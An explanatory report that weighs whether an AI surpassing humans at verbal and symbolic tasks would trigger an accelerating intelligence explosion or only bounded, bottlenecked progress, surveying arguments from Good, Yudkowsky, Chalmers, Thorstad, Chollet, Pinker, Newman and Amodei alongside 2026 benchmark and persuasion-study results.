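# Would a verbally superintelligent AI set off an intelligence explosion, or only bounded progress?

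## What does the question mean, and where do today's systems stand?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones, and progress keeps speeding up for a substantial time. The statistician Irving John Good proposed the idea in 1965, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it can run without causing an explosion. If each round of improvement helps a little less than the one before, progress speeds up at first and then settles down.

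Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work mainly in text and are better with words and symbols than with images. The question is whether that kind of ability would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose such a system surpassed the best humans at everything people do in words and symbols. One view is that it would soon improve itself at an accelerating rate. The other is that it would be like an outstanding scientist, making important discoveries, but only as fast as experiments, computing power and time allow.

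### What "verbally superintelligent" means

The term "verbally superintelligent" has no settled meaning. Even "superintelligence" is used loosely. Scientific American uses it for a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, while a researcher interviewed by Nautilus sees no clear boundary between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do whatever a human mind can. The concepts closest to verbal superintelligence emphasize narrow ability. Gruber (2023), in *Language Savants*, described chatbots as geniuses at language play and idiots elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses "savant" AI, a category that the philosopher Susan Schneider distinguishes from superintelligence proper, and warns that excellence at one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability.

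In this report, a verbally superintelligent system is an AI that exceeds the best humans at tasks done wholly in language and symbols, including code and mathematics, whatever its other abilities. This covers any task whose materials and product are both text, such as writing a program, proving a theorem, planning an experiment, or working out from the logs why a training run failed. The term could also be used more narrowly, for reading, writing and arguing alone. A system that was superintelligent only in that sense might write better than any novelist and win every debate, but there would be little reason to expect it to redesign a neural network.

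The definition rules out less than it seems to, because a model that can write commands as text can operate a computer. Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model that led the rankings in November 2026, takes in text and images but puts out only text, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The main abilities the definition leaves out are seeing, handling objects and doing laboratory work.

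In the working definition, "the best humans" means the best person at each task, so a system must know more law than the best lawyers and more physics than the best physicists. Knowing more law than any physicist and more physics than any lawyer is not enough. The definition sets no minimum lead, so a slight one qualifies. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses "superhuman" for AI that beats the most competent individuals, perhaps only mildly, and "superintelligent" for AI that vastly outstrips them. If a slight lead produced nothing dramatic, that would therefore not contradict someone who expects an explosion from a vast lead.

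### What goes into AI research

When a researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, someone writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the improvement holds at larger sizes, the change goes into the next big training run, which can take three months or more, and then the cycle repeats.

That cycle needs cognitive labour (thinking, coding and planning) and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to run finished products for customers. It also needs data for the models to learn from, and time, because even clever designers must wait for a long training run to finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats compute, data and slow processes as possible brakes on a loop driven by AI labour. It cites a projection that the supply of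 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Recent gains in mathematics and coding have relied on another source of data, with models generating their own attempts and learning from whether those attempts succeed.

A verbally superintelligent system supplies cognitive labour directly. It can make the other inputs more productive, for example by designing cheaper experiments, but it cannot produce more chips through words alone. Its labour also uses chips, so a company with a fixed stock of them has to divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments.

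AI models improve through advances in both hardware and software, and someone who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell the two apart. Hardware advances raise the quality or number of chips. Software advances get more out of the same chips through better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research. Chan and colleagues stress that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

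In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of computing power in notable training runs at about 4.5-fold a year, and estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these amount to more than tenfold a year. If the stock of chips were fixed, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. Chan and colleagues use a newer, faster estimate for that gain, a doubling every 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold a year. In a *software* intelligence explosion, algorithmic progress speeds itself up while the stock of chips stays fixed. This kind of explosion bears most directly on verbal ability because software is written as text.

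### What kind of growth?

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of a curve, and the words for these shapes are easy to misuse. The table shows how four hypothetical quantities that all start at 1 change.

| Type of growth | Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exponential | double each period | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
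| Super-exponential | multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| Levelling off | close two-thirds of the remaining gap to 10 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. An extreme form, singular growth, mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real process does this, so a model that predicts it is missing some limit on growth.

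The quantity in the bottom row, which levels off, is ahead of all the others for two periods, including the explosive one, and ahead of the exponential one for three. Someone who saw only the early figures would wrongly expect it to end up largest. The pace of progress just after a new system arrives, whether fast or slow, is therefore poor evidence about whether an explosion will follow.

Non-exponential progress can still be large, since the bottom row ends at ten times its starting value. An explosion requires the growth *rate* to keep rising. Exponential growth alone isn't enough, because by the efficiency estimates above, AI software is already growing exponentially.

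A one-time speed-up works differently. If a laboratory's efficiency doubles once a period and AI makes its research ten times faster, it gets ten doublings a period. That multiplies efficiency by 1,024 in a single period, more than the super-exponential row reaches in five. If the pace then stays constant, growth is exponential again, only steeper. This would be an enormous event, but not an explosion in the sense of continuing acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the scale by replaying the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. In their version, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

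Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether a one-time speed-up counts. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A single tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months, so it could meet their definition but not one that requires progress to *keep* speeding up. People who expect the same progress may therefore disagree about whether to call it an explosion.

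Whether the curve levels off also depends on what it measures. A test score cannot pass 100%, so it has to level off even if the ability behind it keeps improving. Efficiency is not near any such limit, but it does not separate doing old tasks with fewer resources from doing new ones. Chan and colleagues use a single number for software quality in their model, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how that number should trade off these two kinds of progress.

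### Three claims that travel together

The explosion view usually holds that progress will accelerate, that the acceleration will start as soon as a verbally superintelligent system exists, and that it will go far before anything stops it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

Chan and colleagues give a different answer to each question. They think historical data on AI research suggest that progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all of that research, though the data are limited and the uncertainty is wide. They judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. On how far progress would go, they say only that computational and physical limits must eventually end the process, at a point nobody knows.

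Someone can accept that AI progress will accelerate and still expect the acceleration to be delayed for years by the need for new data centres, or to fade after a tenfold gain. That person fits neither of the usual camps. The first answer is also conditional on full automation of AI research, which is a stronger assumption than verbal superintelligence. How much stronger depends on how much of the research is done in text.

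### Where systems stood in late 2026

AI has been compared directly and carefully with expert humans on one verbal skill, persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who was trying to change that rating, and then rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders, who had cash prizes as an incentive, included ordinary recruits, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

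In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, compared with a control chat on a neutral subject. Debaters fell 6.0 points short of the AI in the first experiment. For the second, Hackenburg and colleagues gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and the gap was still 4.1 points. In the third, canvassers fell 5.9 points short of the AI. No individual persuader did better than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

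The AI's lead seems to come from volume more than from more skilful argument. Its messages averaged 294 words and came back in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words after a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and did about as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the conditions, that number tracked persuasion closely, while the number of accurate claims tracked it less well. The AI's win still counts under the definition, since the task was wholly verbal and the AI got the better result. It is less obvious that volume would help as much in AI research, where someone has to test the ideas.

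The result has limits. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any debater. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. On the other hand, the study may understate what newer systems can do, because the ones it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were already at least a generation old by November 2026.

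Academic knowledge is harder to compare with human ability. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions, with known answers, from across the academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 53% in mid-2026, a record at the time, despite refusing 9% of the questions. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 could use software tools, so its score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the upward trend is clear.

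Testers keep having to replace their tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the leading models had saturated it. In October, the firm replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new set (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 ranked first on it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

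No single person could come near 74% across so many fields. But the score still falls short of the best specialist for each question, because somebody knew the missing quarter of the answers well enough to write them down. Research also has no answer key, unlike an exam. The evidence beyond exams is mixed. AI systems have helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

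Reliability is another weak spot, though it is improving. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family of four closely related prompts. Across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the definition leaves out, so models are presumably more reliable on purely verbal tasks than these scores suggest.

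AI has already crossed the threshold in text persuasion and some kinds of mathematics, but not in other areas. We can therefore partly answer the question by observation. AI companies use these systems in their own research every day, so if verbal ability were enough to start an explosion, their work should show some early acceleration. Its absence would be weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because the abilities still missing, such as steady judgement over weeks of unsupervised work, may be the ones AI needs to carry out the full cycle of improving itself.

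## Why might a verbally superintelligent system improve itself ever faster?

The argument for an explosion fits into one paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Written out as steps, his argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
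2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and so on, which gives an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument depends mostly on the claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity. If design is purely intellectual, anything that thinks better than people will also design better machines than people do. But if it also requires things such as materials or trial runs, better thinking helps with only part of the job. The phrase "and so on" needs support too, because each machine could be better than the last without arriving any sooner. Good called the explosion unquestionable but gave no argument about its speed.

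Good's machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, not only verbal ones. But his argument relies on only one of its abilities, designing machines, and the people who design AI systems work mostly in text. They read papers, write code, edit configuration files and study logs. Chan and colleagues describe AI research as a primarily digital domain with many clear measures of success, and therefore expect companies to automate it before most other work. So Good's argument seems to apply to a verbally superintelligent system too. Good also thought linguistic skill would be especially valuable. The machine would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor, and he suspected that natural language was an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

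Other remarks in the same essay make the substitution harder to justify. Good expected designers to find the right design by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. A system can speculate and theorise in words, but it needs chips to run an experiment. He also pictured a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment", which somebody has to make, and Good (1962) had already suggested that a machine might improve itself by becoming larger.

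### From better machines to faster improvement

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that people improve their tools and knowledge while the brain doing the improving stays much the same. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms, he said, changes the system doing the improving, so each gain alters the rate of later gains. Yudkowsky thought this loop would probably either die out or accelerate sharply, since steady progress would require diminishing returns to cancel the gains almost exactly. He and Hanson disagreed largely about whether one system could get far ahead of the others on its own. Hanson doubted it, because innovations usually come from many firms that trade with and copy one another.

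In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the idea as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a system can do after using its thinking to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average and dies out if it sets off fewer. Part of his evidence that returns are high came from human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in ability. This suggests there may be much room for gains in intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about a system improving itself, because early humans did not use their growing intelligence to design their children's brains.

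The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), identified the argument's crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never passes about 21%. Both cases start with a 10% gain, but only the first leads to superintelligence.

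Chalmers conceded that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence, since it can hold on one scale and fail on another. He also showed that the argument can replace intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If people can create a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can create better programmers still, programming ability will explode unless something intervenes. This version suits a verbally superintelligent system well. But other abilities, such as skill in biology, will rise with programming only if they are correlated with it, and Chalmers considered the extent of that correlation an open question.

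Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it does not imply that the growth rate rises. Gains of 10% per generation produce exponential growth if every generation takes the same time. For the growth rate to rise, generations must get shorter or gains must get larger. Chalmers drew on a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that generations would get shorter. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over chip design. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, speed would grow without limit in a finite time. Yudkowsky later disowned the estimate. It assumes that chip factories speed up along with the designers, which is why later versions of the argument rely mainly on software.

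### Copies, speed and changes of design

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that an AI only as capable as a good AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion if enough copies ran at once. He estimated that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers day and night, more than 100,000 times the research staff of a leading laboratory. He expected them soon to work at least ten times as fast as humans, and thought they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In this version, superintelligence results from the explosion and need not exist beforehand. A verbal system only slightly better than the best humans would therefore be enough, provided it could do the whole job of a researcher.

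The first advantage such a system has over a human genius is that a company can copy it. Educating a person takes more than twenty years and usually doesn't produce a brilliant researcher, whereas a company that has trained a model once can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, defends the possibility of an explosion. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two imagined a machine that could duplicate a talented researcher named Ava. When a laboratory hires more people from a limited pool of talent, the average new recruit gets worse, but each new Ava would be as good as the first.

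A critic in the same discussion replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. Both points seem right, at different scales. The second Ava is probably more useful than the next-best applicant, but the millionth is unlikely to be. Companies can give copies different instructions or further training, which should help, though nobody knows how much variety that would add.

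AI can also work faster. It does not sleep, and engineers can make it think faster by using better chips or running each copy on more of them. With a fixed stock of chips, though, a company that speeds up each copy by giving it more computing power can run fewer copies.

Engineers can change an AI's design, and improvements to it can lead to further improvements. A human researcher cannot rewire part of her brain, compare the new version with the old one on a thousand problems, and change it back if it does worse. Engineers routinely do this to models, and a model that is good at AI research can do it too, usually to its successor rather than itself. Copying a model and running it faster increases research capacity once, and a design change that makes the model cheaper to run or better at research increases it again.

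Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system that is as good, hour for hour, as a strong human researcher. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy that never stops works 8,760, or about 4.4 times as many. If each copy also thinks ten times as fast as a person, it does the work of about 44 people. Together the copies do about 440,000 researcher-years of work each year, compared with 1,000 for a laboratory of 1,000 human researchers. If the copies then find a way to run the same model on half the computing power, the same chips can run 20,000 of them, doubling their output to about 880,000 researcher-years a year.

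The figures in that example are invented, but Chan and colleagues reach larger ones from published data. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, which Chan and colleagues widen to between 2 million and 200 million. The calculation holds only if an expert-level system would cost no more to run than existing ones. It also includes all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which the company would presumably want for paying customers.

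None of these numbers measures progress. In the example, the AI workforce supplies 440 times as many researcher-years as the human laboratory, but some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra workers cannot do them all at once. Members of large teams also duplicate one another's work, and experiments still take computing power and time. If every tenfold increase in researcher-years doubled the pace, progress would be about six times as fast with 440 times the labour. Aschenbrenner similarly forecasts that more than 100,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress roughly tenfold.

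A sixfold increase would still be large. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is a fair reason to think that labour matters, though losing nine-tenths of the researchers might slow progress more than a tenfold expansion would speed it up.

### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers, who replied in 2012 to 26 journal commentaries on his paper, was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the premise he thought most open to attack. The philosopher David Thorstad later challenged this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but attacks the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they exceeded humans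 by as much as humans exceed mice.

He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, partly because rapid growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 fitted an accelerating curve to past population figures. On that curve, the world's population would have become infinite in 2026, but it is actually a little over eight billion.

Thorstad also finds Chalmers's evidence for proportionality weak. Chalmers had pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, although the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. This seems to me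 the right worry about a verbally superintelligent system, because excellence at debate, law or even mathematics need not make it a good designer of AI. Chalmers can avoid the problem by talking only about design ability, but then someone has to show that a verbally superintelligent system has that ability.

Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns has the most evidence behind it. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Productivity in semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

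Chips nevertheless kept improving throughout those years, because companies hired enough extra researchers to make up for the falling productivity. Human researchers are expensive and their numbers grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in a software loop each improvement enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but whether progress slows down depends on how fast the workforce grows relative to the difficulty. Chan and colleagues tentatively expect the workforce to grow faster under full automation.

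Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad infers that one such component is enough to slow down self-improvement, and in AI research the obvious candidate is the computing power needed for experiments. A defender of continuing acceleration can reply that researchers often find ways around a bottleneck, and that a tenfold speed-up would be momentous anyway. But the second reply supports only a one-time speed-up.

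Thorstad's argument from physical limits has less force here. Chalmers agrees that growth must stop somewhere, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. If those limits are very far away, growth could accelerate for a long time before reaching them.

Thorstad's last objection is about measurement. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by hardware. But a linear gain can be large or small depending on the scale. Each additional 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steadily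 rising rating means exponentially rising odds of winning. The objection is also weak against versions of the argument based on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. It applies again if more researchers, or slightly better ones, add less and less to the quality of their ideas.

Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the claim that growth would continue over many orders of magnitude. *Rebooting the singularity* separates weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. An acceleration that multiplied AI capability a hundredfold and then faded would be consistent with much of what Thorstad says. He has shown that nobody has good grounds for great confidence in an explosion on the original scale, but not that a shorter one is unlikely.

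### What "immediate" adds

None of the arguments above supports the claim that a verbally superintelligent system would set off an *immediate* explosion. That claim means the explosion would start when the system arrived, without waiting for another invention, a new data centre or the automation of whatever the system still cannot do. It also suggests a timescale of days or weeks. Yudkowsky expected something like this in 2008, a jump that might take weeks or even hours. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), allowed for a slower takeoff. According to Thorstad, Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and thought it highly likely that takeoff would be one or the other.

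Many people who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously reject the word "explosion". Chalmers used "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on philosophical criticism of the hypothesis, calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable but says it is still credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

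One reason for delay is that the first system to beat the best humans at verbal tasks may still lack some ability that AI research requires. People would then still have to do part of the research, which would limit its speed. Another reason is that even a very good design for a new model is of little use until a long training run has finished. Chan and colleagues mention a partial workaround, which is to keep improving an existing model after its main training run, but they do not know how far this can go.

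Accelerating growth can also begin slowly. Chan and colleagues consider a favourable case in which AI does all the research and no other bottleneck appears. Software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time, as it does now, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. But after the first six months, efficiency has doubled only about 1.4 times, compared with 1.3 times on the present trend.

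## Why might it act more like a Nobel laureate, with important but limited discoveries?

Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have great impact and open a door to further understanding, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025). A discovery can meet all three criteria without improving the brains of the scientists who build on it.

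In the laureate model, a verbally superintelligent system makes several major discoveries, but each depends on instruments, collaborators and years of tests, and none makes the next system much more capable. "Limited" refers to the pace of discovery rather than its importance, since one of the discoveries might be a cure for Parkinson's disease.

The model assumes that tests are slow and that discoveries do little to improve the next system, and either could be true without the other. Progress can still speed up despite slow tests if each discovery greatly improves the next system, though over years rather than weeks. If tests are quick but the discoveries do nothing for the next system, there may be a great many discoveries, arriving at a steady rate. For example, a thousand laureates who each make one great discovery a decade will make about 100 every year.

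### Exceptional minds in ordinary surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published in November 2017, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, other people and their tools. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words, could have made little use of the gift. Chollet thought our surroundings hold us back more than our brains do, even today.

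Chollet also pointed to people with extremely high IQs. If the brain alone determined what people achieve, they would solve problems that everyone else had given up on and gain extraordinary power, but mostly they don't. No individual builds an AI alone either, since that takes a whole civilisation with its books, computers and mathematics. He concluded that a superhuman AI could no more build something greater than itself than any of us can.

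Yudkowsky answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. He wrote that exceptional people tell us little about superintelligence because all human brains share nearly the same design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, or 10,000 times faster. The cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no primate could reach the Moon.

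His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from nothing in three days and far surpassed the human masters. This shows that the best human performance need not be the limit. But Go suits his argument unusually well, because its rules are exact and the program's entire environment was inside the computer, where it could play against itself millions of times. Chollet's argument still applies wherever a computer cannot supply the environment, as when a chemist needs to know what a new drug does to a human liver.

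One of Chollet's arguments was bad. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the theorem trivial. It averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns, where a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help you predict the next toss. In the actual world, patterns are common, and some methods find them better than others.

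Another computer scientist, Boaz Barak (2017), agreed in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence alone rarely explains why a person had great influence. But he thought a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. He also thought science was already accelerating, because it builds its own tools. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

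Chollet had claimed the opposite in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), describing progress in every field he knew as roughly linear. He later wrote that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, though the resources going into science had grown exponentially. It is hard to say who is right, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics. Even if Chollet is right, progress might have slowed without the extra researchers.

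In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet made the argument without relying on any claim about IQ. He granted that self-improvement is real and that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but objected that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In his reply for MIRI, he guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. So he expects bottlenecks to absorb 95% of the gain, but considers the remaining 5% enough to transform the field.

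### Is there one thing to have more of?

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that the word "superintelligence" refers to anything. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published on Aaronson's blog in 2022, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules, so he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to keep building better gadgets, but never a single machine that is good at everything.

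In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's powers. He argued that some machines fly and others see with X-rays, but each relies on its own technology, not on a general "superpower". Scott Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have mocked the general-purpose computer in the same way, by asking why one device should play music, carry letters and do sums.

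Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence, but he offered an example he thought almost anyone would accept: an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said and thinks a thousand times faster. It would get from special to general relativity in less than four days, instead of the ten years Einstein took.

Pinker was not persuaded, writing that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas and that faster thinking would not have improved his advice on world politics. Pinker also argued that the space of possible theories is so vast that searching it a thousand times faster would make little difference. Aaronson replied that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for looking in the right places, and the extra speed would add to that.

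Pinker also argued that theories need data from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which produce results only as fast as the physical world allows. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. Aaronson had already conceded this, since his Einstein has to wait for what feels like ages while human physicists run the experiments.

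The doubt that intelligence is a single quantity matters little here, because the definition of a verbally superintelligent system lists tasks rather than an amount of intelligence. Recent evidence also counts against it. A single language model now does well on exams across the academic disciplines, which we would not expect if intelligence were a collection of separate gadgets. Driving is a mixed case. Pinker gave it as an example of a single task that AI would not master for years, perhaps decades. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune, but engineers built them specifically to drive, as Pinker would have expected. His point about data from the world has held up better, and it supports the laureate model however one defines intelligence.

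### Feedback that runs out

Systems that help to improve themselves are common, and most have not improved explosively. The software engineer Steve Newman collected examples in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). Teachers train other teachers, but teaching has not improved at a runaway pace. Engineers design chips with software that runs faster on better chips, and chips have improved quickly but not uncontrollably.

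Newman gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets, then spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost of the research. The savings could pay for more research, but this feedback is far too weak to build on itself.

He applied the same reasoning to AI. If AI does half the tasks in AI research, it roughly doubles the effective staff, and if it does nine-tenths, it multiplies the effective staff by ten. Once AI does everything, the number of chips limits the size of the workforce, which he guessed would be about 100 times the original. But the computing power for experiments would not grow a hundredfold, so many new ideas would have to wait to be tested. He could imagine several years of progress at double speed, or the larger workforce only just maintaining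 the existing pace.

Newman's examples show a wider range of outcomes than his conclusion suggests. The widget factory never takes off, but smartphone sales grew explosively for about five years before the market filled up, and an invasive species may spread until it has covered all the territory it can reach. Each has a limit, but the limit need not be close. Newman thought it conceivable that AI better than the best researchers would set off rapid acceleration within months or years.

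Some of his reasons for caution have also weakened since 2023. He expected language models to level off well short of superhuman general ability, and he doubted that training on human writing could take them past human level. In mathematics and coding, models now also learn from their own attempts. When he wrote, AI did only routine coding, and he named a move to higher-level research work as a sign to watch for.

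### What intelligence has to wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested making the disagreement more precise by asking of any task how much being smarter would help, and how soon. He called this the marginal returns to intelligence, by analogy with the marginal returns to labour or land in economics. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from another pilot, however good.

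Amodei listed five things that intelligence may have to wait for or work around. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and each experiment may depend on the result of the one before. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. People impose limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that no one can change.

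Most of these limits weaken over time. A clever enough biologist might invent a test in cell cultures that replaces one in live animals, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expected the limits to restrict progress severely at first, then gradually less as intelligence was used to get around them. He rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

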